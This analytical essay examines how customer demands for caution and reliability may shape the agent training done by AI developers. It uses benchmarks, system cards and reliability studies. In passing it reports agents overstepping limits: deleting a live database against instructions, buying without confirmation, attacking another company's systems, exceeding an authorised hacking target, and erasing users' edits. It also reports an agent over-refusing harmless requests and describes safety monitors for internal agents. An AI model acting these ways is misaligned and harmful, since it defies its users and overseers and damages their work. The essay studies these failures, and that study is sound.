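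On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. A score above 70% therefore means that a model passed some of the broken tasks, perhaps because certain tests accept incomplete fixes. Heavy training on similar tasks could explain the rapid rise, but so could general improvements in the models.

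OpenAI stopped using both benchmarks because they measured ability badly. It chose longer tasks to replace SWE-bench Verified, even though most companies surveyed by Pan and colleagues had recently been stopping their agents within ten steps. This is some evidence that customers' limits don't determine the length of benchmark tasks.

### What agent benchmarks score

SWE-bench Verified requires a little restraint, since an agent fails if it breaks something the tests cover. But the score doesn't depend on whether the agent asked before making a risky change. In 18.8% of the problems OpenAI examined, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned. A careful programmer would ask what the customer wanted, but the model has nobody to ask, so it has to guess.

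Newer benchmarks also mainly report how much work an agent completes. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it listed scores of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests agents that operate a computer. The OSWorld figure is a "partial score", so it isn't simply a count of finished tasks. Neither figure shows how often the agent exceeded its permissions. An agent may still fail individual tasks for doing something forbidden, but a customer couldn't separate those failures from ordinary mistakes from the total alone.

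Scoring agents by the tasks they complete can discourage developers from training them to be cautious. Suppose an agent can finish 70% of a benchmark's tasks, and its developer trains it to stop for approval in one task out of ten. If nobody answers and the agent scores zero on those tasks, its score falls to about 63%. That loss is about as large as Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OSWorld 2.0. The developer can avoid the loss without making the model less careful for customers, for example by telling it during the test that no user is available. But then the benchmark still gives the developer no reason to train the agent to ask for approval.

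METR's time horizon measures completion across tasks of different lengths. METR, the organisation whose estimate Anthropic used in its study of autonomy, records how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

Here P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, May 2026).

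If k is 1, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person less than ten minutes. This value of k is invented, and the curve may be a poor guide so far below the horizon. Still, the example shows how a developer could report an impressive result while a cautious customer, such as a bank, saw little work it could safely hand over. If training doubles the horizon and k stays the same, the ten minutes also double, so training for long tasks would help that customer too.

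Some tests measure whether agents respect limits, and OpenAI published several such results for Astra. On computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in 9.5%. Another test gave the models a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra also never tried to get around a refusal from Codex's automatic reviewer, even when OpenAI had made the reviewer easy to evade and the task could not be completed without evading it.

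OpenAI ran these tests on its own model, so the results deserve more caution than those from a benchmark that outsiders can run. But OpenAI also compared Astra with a rival's models, which shows that a developer can compete on restraint as well as on completion. Cautious customers are an obvious audience for that comparison. However, OpenAI attributes the test with impossible tasks to lessons from the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, when its own agents attacked another company's systems. It doesn't mention a request from customers.

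### What OpenAI and Anthropic want agents to do for them

Both developers also want agents that can do AI research. In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, predicted that the company would have an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a more advanced AI researcher by March 2028. The Information, which reported the prediction, called automated research a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI.

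On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) declared that the company had met its first goal, a "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By March 2028 it wants an automated researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. People at OpenAI still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what its agents produce.

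OpenAI itself made the measurements behind this claim. It had an AI classifier judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's intern therefore still often needs help with work that would take a person less than a day, although OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of several days.

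Anthropic measures how much of its research and development Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

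Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to rate the work. Outsiders can't repeat the rating without those records. Even if the ratings are accurate, "leads" means that a person supervises, so 26% isn't the share of research that Claude does alone. Anthropic also reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it added to its products and systems in May 2026. That figure doesn't measure how much of the work Claude leads, because an engineer can direct Claude closely while it writes nearly all the code.

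### Why a developer might pay for longer tasks without customers

A developer that relies heavily on its own agents benefits directly when they need less attention. In a study of Anthropic's own workforce, which the company published in October 2026, agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for people, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* In a ten-hour session, that means two hours of work and eight of waiting. If the agent did the same work with half as many stops, and each wait was as long as before, the session would take six hours.

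Idle agents cost little, so saving employees' time matters more. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) notes that these hours count computing and tool use, which may not be useful work. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced could have taken more than half the working week. An agent that works longer but still needs someone to read all its output would therefore save less time than its hours suggest.

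OpenAI's spending also shows how much it values agents. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. The computation costs OpenAI less than this, but when chips are scarce, it may be giving up sales to run its own agents. In the earlier example of a developer deciding when to stop training, a developer like OpenAI would put a high value on its own use.

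A developer can check its internal agents constantly and still use their ability to work for a long time. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before it ran, usually within seconds. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. If blocks were spread evenly, an agent that made 200 decisions would have about a 0.4% chance of being blocked. A bank that sends every action to a person can't use its agents' ability to work for a long time in the same way.

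The strongest evidence that internal use of AI is valuable comes from METR, which examined Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 with access to unpublished results and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic now progresses about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, but was very unsure of that share.

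A developer that could speed up its research this much would have good reason to train better research agents even if it sold none. But METR's estimate has weaknesses. Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR considered most useful, and METR's index uses tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement. METR also found that Anthropic's researchers mainly use Claude as an assistant. Most of the benefit so far has therefore come from AI that works alongside people, and the extra value of agents that work alone for days is still a forecast.

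### Why commercial and internal motives are hard to separate

The same training also makes money. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* credits Anthropic's early focus on coding with attracting a steady stream of business customers. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Most of it comes from businesses that pay per token, so Anthropic earns more when customers let an agent keep working. Anthropic could therefore choose the same long coding tasks for training whether it wanted only to increase sales or only to automate research.

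A few large customers could also have disproportionate influence. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. If one of the largest asked for agents that could work overnight, Anthropic would have reason to listen, even if thousands of smaller customers kept all their approval gates.

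Anthropic treats automated research as a commercial goal, according to one reading of the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026 for its stock market listing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and takes Anthropic to expect that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The prospectus deserves more weight than a remark on a podcast because a company can face legal claims over misleading statements in a prospectus. But Anthropic also has to persuade investors, who want to hear that research agents will lead to profits.

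OpenAI announced its research goals a year before it declared the first one met, so it didn't invent the aim afterwards to explain the result. But it was already selling coding agents when it announced the goals, so the timing doesn't rule out a commercial motive. It's also unclear from the goals whether OpenAI would have trained as heavily for long tasks if those agents had sold badly.

The motives are easier to tell apart where customers and researchers want different things. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", and presents the model as better at following a company's templates and making slides. AI researchers have little need for either skill, so this training is good evidence that customers' work influences the weights. But it concerns the work customers do rather than the limits they put on agents. Training an agent to find faults in a developer's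 own training runs would be evidence of an internal motive, since few customers could use that skill.

Outsiders rarely see such details. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital, because benchmarks may not reflect how much research AI actually automates. These measures would show how far automation has gone, but not why a company pursued it.

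Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would help show whether customers' restrictions change what it trains. The most useful figure the evaluators could publish on this question is how much reinforcement learning goes to each kind of task, and who asked for it. OpenAI has shown how it divided part of its training computation between Astra and other models, and Anthropic has published the share of its research computation that went to safety. Neither figure separates the tasks a developer chose for its customers from those it chose for its own researchers.

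## Demand for reliability, structured outputs and adherence to company policy

Companies that limit their agents also want developers to train those agents to behave predictably. A bank may have no use for a model that can work for 16 hours, but it needs the model to apply the same refund rule every day. If customers' caution has changed what developers train, the change is most likely to be in training for reliability.

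Developers can make an agent more predictable by training the model or by adding software around it. Software can guarantee that an output has the right format, but not that the agent has understood a company's rules, so a customer that wants its rules followed depends much more on the model's training.

### How OpenAI made outputs fit a customer's format

Suppose an insurer's agent reads a claim and passes the details to the insurer's payment software. The software needs JSON, a standard text format for data, with fields for the claim number, amount and date. If the model adds a sentence or leaves out a bracket, the software can't read the result. The insurer can describe the fields it needs in a schema, but until August 2024 OpenAI couldn't guarantee that its models' output would match one. Before then, programmers rewrote their prompts, used open-source tools or simply resent the request.

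OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o to understand complicated schemas. On OpenAI's own test, this version matched the schema 93% of the time, compared with less than 40% for an older version of GPT-4. Some of that difference probably came from general progress between the two models. OpenAI then added constrained decoding, and the score rose to 100%.

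A model writes one token at a time and can normally choose any token in its vocabulary. With constrained decoding, software determines before each choice which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. At the start of the insurer's record, the model can write an opening curly bracket but not the word "Sure". Partway through a field name, another curly bracket would break the format, so the software excludes it. To do this quickly, OpenAI's system converts each new schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every valid output. The conversion usually takes less than ten seconds and delays only the first request that uses the schema.

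Constrained decoding doesn't change a model's weights. OpenAI made it available for tool calls by GPT-3.5 Turbo and older versions of GPT-4, models it had trained long before. Tools such as jsonformer already offered the same guarantee for models with public weights, as Willison noted in *OpenAI* (2024), a blog post about the launch.

A 7% failure rate matters a great deal to an agent that makes many calls. If it makes 20 calls in one job and each has a 93% chance of being readable, all 20 will be readable only 23% of the time. If the agent can retry each failed call once, and the retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, this rises to 91%. Constrained decoding removes most of these failures, though an output can still break the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its output limit.

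The guarantee covers only the format. The agent could enter $9,000 for a $900 claim, and the record would still fit the schema. OpenAI acknowledged that such mistakes can still happen, and suggested adding examples to the instructions or splitting the task into simpler subtasks. At launch, OpenAI's zero data retention option also didn't cover the schemas, which was a drawback for some of the most careful customers.

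### Whose instructions the model follows

A grammar cannot define, token by token, what it means to obey a refund rule. A customer-service agent works under the developer's general rules, written instructions from the company that deploys it (often called the operator) and the user's requests. The operator needs its rules to take priority when a user asks for an exception, and the developer needs its safety rules to take priority over both. All three reach the model through training or as text, so the order of priority depends largely on what the model has learned.

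A developer can train a model to put the operator's instructions above the user's by using conversations in which the two conflict. For example, the operator allows refunds for 30 days, and a user who claims to be the store manager asks for one on day 45. The grader rewards the agent for declining and penalises it for issuing the refund. The developer also needs conversations in which the user's request is allowed, because a model trained only on conflicts could learn to refuse everything.

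OpenAI says its o-series models, which reason at length before answering, can reason about its safety policies when they receive a potentially unsafe request, through a method called deliberative alignment. OpenAI sets those policies itself, but a rule such as a refund limit differs between operators, so the model has to get it from the instructions it is given.

A developer would have reason to train models to put operators' instructions above users' even if no operator asked for it. If users can easily talk a model out of a refund rule, they may also be able to talk it out of the developer's safety rules. Better obedience to operators is therefore weak evidence that operators influenced the training.

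Some failures show why operators still rely on the wrapper. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study, cites Replit's coding agent, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's browser agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. If Replit's agent had been given a login without permission to delete the database, whether it followed the instruction would have mattered much less.

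### How τ-bench tests whether an agent follows company rules

The best-known test of policy adherence is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which came from Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. The test gives an agent a written policy, a set of tools and the database of an invented shop or airline. A second language model plays the customer and follows instructions the agent can't see.

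In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she can't do both, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else in the database and tell her the two amounts, $54.04 and $41.64. Software checks the final database and the agent's messages.

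τ-bench divides the company's rules between the tools and the policy document. If the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the airline's baggage allowance, which depends on membership and cabin class, appears only in the policy. The booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, so this rule depends on the model.

GPT-4o, the best model in 2024, passed 61% of the shop's tasks and 35% of the airline's. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from its instructions, its score fell by only about four percentage points at the shop, but from 33% to 11% at the airline. GPT-4o had apparently been relying on common sense at the shop, where most of the rules were what anyone would expect. A company with ordinary rules could therefore overestimate how much an agent uses its policy.

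Among 36 failed conversations at the shop, more than half involved a wrong detail, such as the wrong lamp or the wrong total. In about a quarter, the agent made a wrong decision because it misunderstood the shop's rules or how the shop worked. Many of the failures were therefore mistakes rather than disobedience, so better policy adherence requires more capability as well as a stronger tendency to obey.

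The scoring also misses some policy violations. The policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that skips this step can still pass because the database ends up the same. A developer that trained on this score alone would reward an agent equally whether or not it asked.

### Why repeated success falls so fast

A company that serves thousands of customers cares whether the agent handles the same request correctly every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate for that task is

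pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The benchmark then averages this over all tasks. For example, an agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts has 45 possible pairs of attempts, and 36 of them contain no failure, so its pass^2 is 80%. A more common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test several solutions and keep the one that works, but an airline can't cancel a passenger's flight eight times and keep the best result.

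If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of success, eight attempts all succeed 43% of the time (0.9^8). At 99%, they all succeed 92% of the time. But an agent that always passes the same 90% of its tasks and always fails the rest also averages 90%, and its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, is 90%. Consistent failures are much easier for a company to manage, because it can assign those tasks to a person.

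GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding in all eight attempts at the same task, was just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have handled some tasks reliably and others hardly at all.

CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, from a more recent competition for agents, shows how measuring success across repeated attempts can change which model looks best. GPT-5.2 averaged 68% on single attempts and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 67%, but Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three attempts on 58% of tasks, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2. A company that cared about repeated success would choose Opus 4.6, although each model failed at least one of three attempts on more than half of the tasks with ambiguous requests.

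### Newer versions and recent scores

Several newer benchmarks build on τ-bench. In τ²-bench, customers can use tools too, as when a phone company talks someone through a repair. It adds 114 telecom tasks, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), which applies reinforcement learning to agents that talk with users over several turns. τ-trait varies the simulated customers' personalities and adds telecom and telehealth tasks. *CAST* (2026), a method for training reliable agents on long tasks, reports results on both τ-bench and τ-trait. Researchers are therefore already training agents to do better on policy tests.

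Published scores are hard to compare. In April 2026, Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, listed Step-3.5-Flash first on τ-bench with 88.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twelfth with 62.9%, but the results came from different set-ups, including different models playing the customer. One entry comes from Google's own evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro, so at least one large developer reports its results on the test. LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* covers only four models on τ³-bench, a later version, and the best, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored 72.9%.

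The Princeton researchers ran all their models the same way, which makes their scores more useful. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because earlier research had found errors in the other 24. GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 79.5% in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and its predecessor had 60.3% in Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so these scores may understate what its current models can do.

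### Whether reliability has kept pace with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Besides the airline tasks, they used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps. Each model attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

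Their reliability score is the average of three other scores. Consistency measures whether repeated attempts have similar results, actions and costs. Robustness measures how well the agent copes with rewording, faults and changed formats. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

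Over 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both the airline tasks and GAIA, but reliability rose only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Models became better at estimating how often they would succeed overall, and the newest ones broke fewer rules. Models made little progress in getting the same result when they repeated a task. Some could still fail when a request was reworded slightly, such as from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".

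These findings are easy to misread because the researchers designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. For a task that an agent passes with probability p, their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)^2, which is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. A model that improves from never solving a task to solving it half the time therefore falls from 1 to 0 in consistency on that task.

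A customer wants an agent that is both consistent and right. If A is the accuracy and C is the average outcome consistency, the chance that two attempts at the same task both succeed is

A − (1 − C) / 4.

The table applies this formula to Princeton's results for the airline tasks.

| Measure | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Chance that two attempts both succeed (calculated) | 55% | 75% |
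| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Tasks with no rule violation | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Outcome consistency barely changed, but the chance of succeeding twice in a row rose by about 20 percentage points, as much as accuracy did. The small number of attempts makes both calculated figures slightly too high, and the two models may have used different reasoning settings. Still, a company running such an agent would probably notice a large improvement. Consistency also fails to track repeated success on GAIA. Princeton's *Consistency on GAIA* ranks an agent with 35% accuracy above one with 75%, but the first would succeed twice in a row on about 27% of tasks and the second on about 66%.

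The study therefore provides good evidence that accuracy can improve without agents becoming equally consistent, but it is poor evidence that customers have gained little. It covers only two benchmarks, with one set-up for each. Many models' robustness scores were already close to the maximum, which left little room for the overall score to rise.

GPT-5.5 did no better than GPT-5.2 on rule violations, the measure closest to a cautious company's concerns. With only 26 tasks, the small decline could be chance. A judge model looked for violations such as skipping an identity check, refunding the wrong amount, or giving in to a customer's emotional appeals or false claims of authority. Customers talked GPT-5.5 out of the airline's policy in at most 6.4% of tasks, the share in which it broke any rule. The true share is probably lower, because wrong amounts of money were the most common violation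 across all the models.

That is fairly good obedience, but the test was easy. It excluded deliberate attacks, and a fraudster might get an agent to break policy more often than the simulated customers did. GPT-4o, the judge, is an older model and may have missed some violations. GPT-5.5's violations averaged 0.6 on a scale where a medium violation counts 0.5 and a severe one 1.

### What developers have credited to customers

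In its announcement of structured outputs, OpenAI wrote that the trained model's 93% "still did not meet the reliability that developers need", where "developers" means the programmers who build on OpenAI's models. The feature was a response to that shortfall, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI responds to ‘very popular demand’ with launch of key LLM safety* (2024) called it the one that programmers had requested most.

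OpenAI added software after the training because the trained model still fell short on schemas, but that shortfall only indirectly explains why OpenAI trained the model for schemas in the first place. OpenAI doesn't name the customers or say how many had asked. The episode is good evidence that demand for reliability can affect training, but it doesn't connect that demand to restrictions on agents, since a start-up that gives its agents complete freedom also needs readable JSON.

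Unreliability was the most common concern about AI in Anthropic's study of more than 80,000 people around the world, which Rabanser and colleagues cite. Such a survey can inform a training plan, but it doesn't show which tasks Anthropic added or dropped in response.

The uneven progress in the Princeton study is a less direct clue. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers may have deliberately trained for safety and realistic confidence, since both improved noticeably, but they can't confirm this because developers keep their training methods private. *Key Findings*, the study's online summary, goes further and calls the improvement evidence that "intentional optimization works". The paper's wording is safer, because more capable models might have improved in these ways without special training.

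How reinforcement learning works may help explain why consistency has lagged. Barber and Denain heard that developers might drop a task once a model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, the model would pass eight attempts in a row only 6% of the time. Continuing to 99% is inefficient because 92% of groups of eight attempts would by then contain no failure, and the model would learn nothing from them.

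A developer that mainly wanted to extend what its model can do would move on to harder tasks and hope that the easier ones improved too, while one that wanted to satisfy a bank would keep training on the same tasks to remove the last few failures. Continued training on tasks a model already passed nine times in ten would therefore be a good sign of demand for reliability. It would be an even stronger sign if the tasks came from businesses, because a developer's own researchers can usually rerun a failed experiment and so have less need for reliability.

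### Why companies give longer tasks to a more reliable agent

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable as it gains autonomy. A programmer who reviews every suggestion can use an agent that is right 90% of the time because she catches its mistakes, but nobody would catch them if an airline let the same agent issue refunds alone. If the airline requires approval for refunds for this reason, it could drop the requirement if better training made the agent reliable enough.

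Because mistakes accumulate over a long job, a small gain in reliability could have a large effect. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake ruins the job, a company that accepts one failed job in ten can allow up to

n = ln(0.9) / ln(p)

steps without a check. If p is 99%, it can allow 10 steps, and if p is 99.9%, it can allow 105. The company is exactly as cautious as before, since it still accepts one failure in ten, but it now lets the agent work ten times as long.

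Some evidence suggests that companies would loosen their limits on AI agents if models became more reliable. The production teams surveyed by Pan and colleagues ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as a much greater difficulty than governance, and Claude Code users approved fewer actions by hand as they gained experience. But neither finding shows a company loosening its limits because a new model made fewer mistakes.

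A company could also use the improvement to reduce failures, keeping its ten-step limit and having one job in a hundred fail instead of one in ten. If the law or its own rules require a person to approve a payment, a better agent won't remove that requirement. The worst failure may also matter more than the number of failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless while a few are catastrophic. An agent that works for 105 steps can also do more damage before anyone notices, so a sensible company might set its limit well below the one the formula gives.

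Companies could also delegate more easily if an agent could tell which jobs it was likely to fail, because they could send those to a person and let the agent finish the rest alone. The Princeton researchers tested this by comparing the confidence agents expressed after successes and after failures. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 expressed more confidence in a success than in a failure 72% of the time, up from 57% for GPT-5.2. Guessing would give 50%, and a bank that relied on GPT-5.5's confidence would still miss many of the agent's mistakes. On GAIA, models in general had not clearly improved at this.

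A developer might therefore train for reliability because banks demand it, because it wants banks to allow longer jobs, or because its own agents keep failing halfway through an experiment. All three are reasons to reduce mistakes per step. *CAST* combines these aims by training agents for long tasks and measuring whether they succeed repeatedly. Training that improved an agent only on short jobs would be clearer evidence of cautious customers' influence, but making fewer mistakes per step usually improves performance on both short and long jobs.

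## Training agents to ask before consequential actions

Even a reliable agent will sometimes be about to make a serious mistake. A developer can train the model to stop and ask before it acts. Every customer then gets this behavior, including those who have turned off their approval gates.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent is about to delete a folder. There is a probability p that she still needs the folder, and losing it would cost her C minutes of work. Answering a question would cost her c minutes. If she always notices a mistake when the agent asks, asking is worthwhile when

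pC > c.

If an agent has a 2% chance of being wrong to delete a folder, and a mistake would lose a user 500 minutes of work, deleting it without asking loses her 10 minutes on average. Asking interrupts her for only 1 minute, so the agent should ask.

Dividing both sides by C shows that asking saves time on average when the chance of a mistake is above c/C. For a mistake that takes 500 minutes to fix, this threshold is 0.2%, so asking saves as much time as it takes if one question in 500 prevents a mistake. For a mistake that takes five minutes to fix, the threshold is 20%, or one question in five. A model trained to ask whenever it is less than 95% sure would therefore ask too often about trivial actions and too seldom about destructive ones.

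Asking helps less if she approves some mistakes without noticing them. If she catches half, asking prevents an average loss of 5 minutes instead of 10, so it is still worthwhile. Because of approval fatigue, a needless question can also make the next one less useful.

Asking is harder to justify at night. If the agent stops at midnight to ask and she answers at eight, the job is delayed by eight hours. Suppose the company considers that delay as bad as losing 15 minutes of her time. Asking then takes the equivalent of 16 minutes of her time and saves only 10, so the agent would do better to delete the folder and carry on.

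The agent would do even better to test the action first, by listing what the command would delete and checking whether any program still uses those files. If the check takes 0.2 minutes and catches 95% of mistakes, the remaining risk is 0.1%, an average loss of half a minute. The total for checking and then deleting is 0.7 minutes, less than for asking even when she is at her desk. The agent could also back up the folder, which would reduce the harm from a mistake, though not its likelihood. A developer that wants agents to work unattended therefore has reason to train them to test actions and make backups as well as to ask.

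An agent can't settle some questions with a test because only the user knows the answer. If the agent is 70% sure which of two reports she wants, and writing the wrong one would waste 40 minutes, guessing wastes an average of 12 minutes. These questions delay the work least at the start of a job, before she leaves.

All of this depends on the agent's ability to estimate p, but in the Princeton reliability tests even GPT-5.5 often couldn't tell its successes from its failures. An agent that often misjudges its own decisions will ask at the wrong moments, whatever threshold its developer intended.

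### Purchases, emails and permissions

Operator, which OpenAI released in January 2025, was an agent that used a web browser by looking at the screen and working a mouse and keyboard. This makes a simple approval gate hard to build. Software around a coding agent can recognise a command that deletes files, but software around Operator detects a click at some point on the screen, which might open a photograph or place an order. Knowing when to ask requires understanding the page, and the model is the obvious candidate for that job.

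OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a policy that ranked tasks and actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. The policy required Operator to ask before actions such as completing a purchase, sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI had Operator refuse tasks it considered too risky even with confirmation, including trading stocks and making bank transactions.

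OpenAI first tested the model without these protections on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 mistakes that caused some nuisance, eight of which users could have reversed within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email sent to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong item in a food order and a medicine reminder set for the wrong date.

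These results show why asking selectively is useful. If each of the eight minor mistakes took three minutes to fix, fixing them would take an average of about 0.24 minutes per task, less than a one-minute question. If each of the five serious mistakes took an hour, the average would be 3 minutes per task, more than the question. A list of risky actions could also miss mistakes like the one with the medicine reminder, because setting a reminder looks harmless until one knows what it is for.

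OpenAI tested Operator with the protections in place on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where the policy required it. OpenAI estimates that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If that estimate rests on the 92% figure, it optimistically assumes that users catch nearly every mistake they are shown.

ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025, combining Operator's browsing with research tools, a command line and access to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases that required it, compared with 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for a version built on the newer o3 model. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many of the apparent failures were errors in the test.

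OpenAI also measured three kinds of critical action separately. ChatGPT agent asked every time before it completed a financial transaction or edited permissions, such as those on a shared document, and 99.9% of the time before it sent a high-stakes message. The difference between 91% and 99.9% recall matters most in long jobs. If a job includes 20 actions that need confirmation, and the agent's misses are independent, an agent with 91% recall asks about all of them only 15% of the time, compared with 98% for an agent with 99.9% recall.

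Recall doesn't measure how often an agent asks unnecessarily. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% and be useless, and OpenAI didn't publish how often either agent asked without good reason. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator extra cautious for its first release, and a related result suggests that this made it refuse more harmless requests. On a standard test of refusals, Operator wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o, the model it was based on.

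OpenAI supplemented the trained behaviour with a "watch mode" in both products, which paused the agent on sensitive sites such as email when the user became inactive or left the page. Watch mode was part of the software around the model, so it prevented long unattended work on those sites no matter how well the model had learned to ask.

### Rewarding Codex for leaving users' edits alone

Coding agents can erase unsaved work while carrying out simple requests, such as OpenAI's examples of "clean the folder" and "reset the branch". OpenAI's Codex models were especially likely to cause such damage when they came across the user's own edits.

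Suppose, as an invented example, that a user's edit conflicts with an agent's plan. The agent passes the task's tests 90% of the time if it undoes the edit and 60% of the time if it works around it. Training with a grader that checks only the tests makes the agent more likely to undo the edit. If passing is worth one point and the grader adds a bonus for leaving the edit alone, working around the edit scores higher on average only if the bonus exceeds 0.3 points.

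In November 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with a reward for not reverting a simulated user's edits. OpenAI didn't publish the size of the reward. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for the next model, and OpenAI repeated it for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Scores reportedly rose from 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, which predates this training, to 0.88 for GPT-5.3-Codex. If the score is the share of cases in which the model behaved safely, failures fell by about two-thirds. General improvements between the models could explain some of the rise, but much of it likely came from rewarding the behaviour the test measures. Because the training targeted that behaviour, the score is weaker evidence about other kinds of damage.

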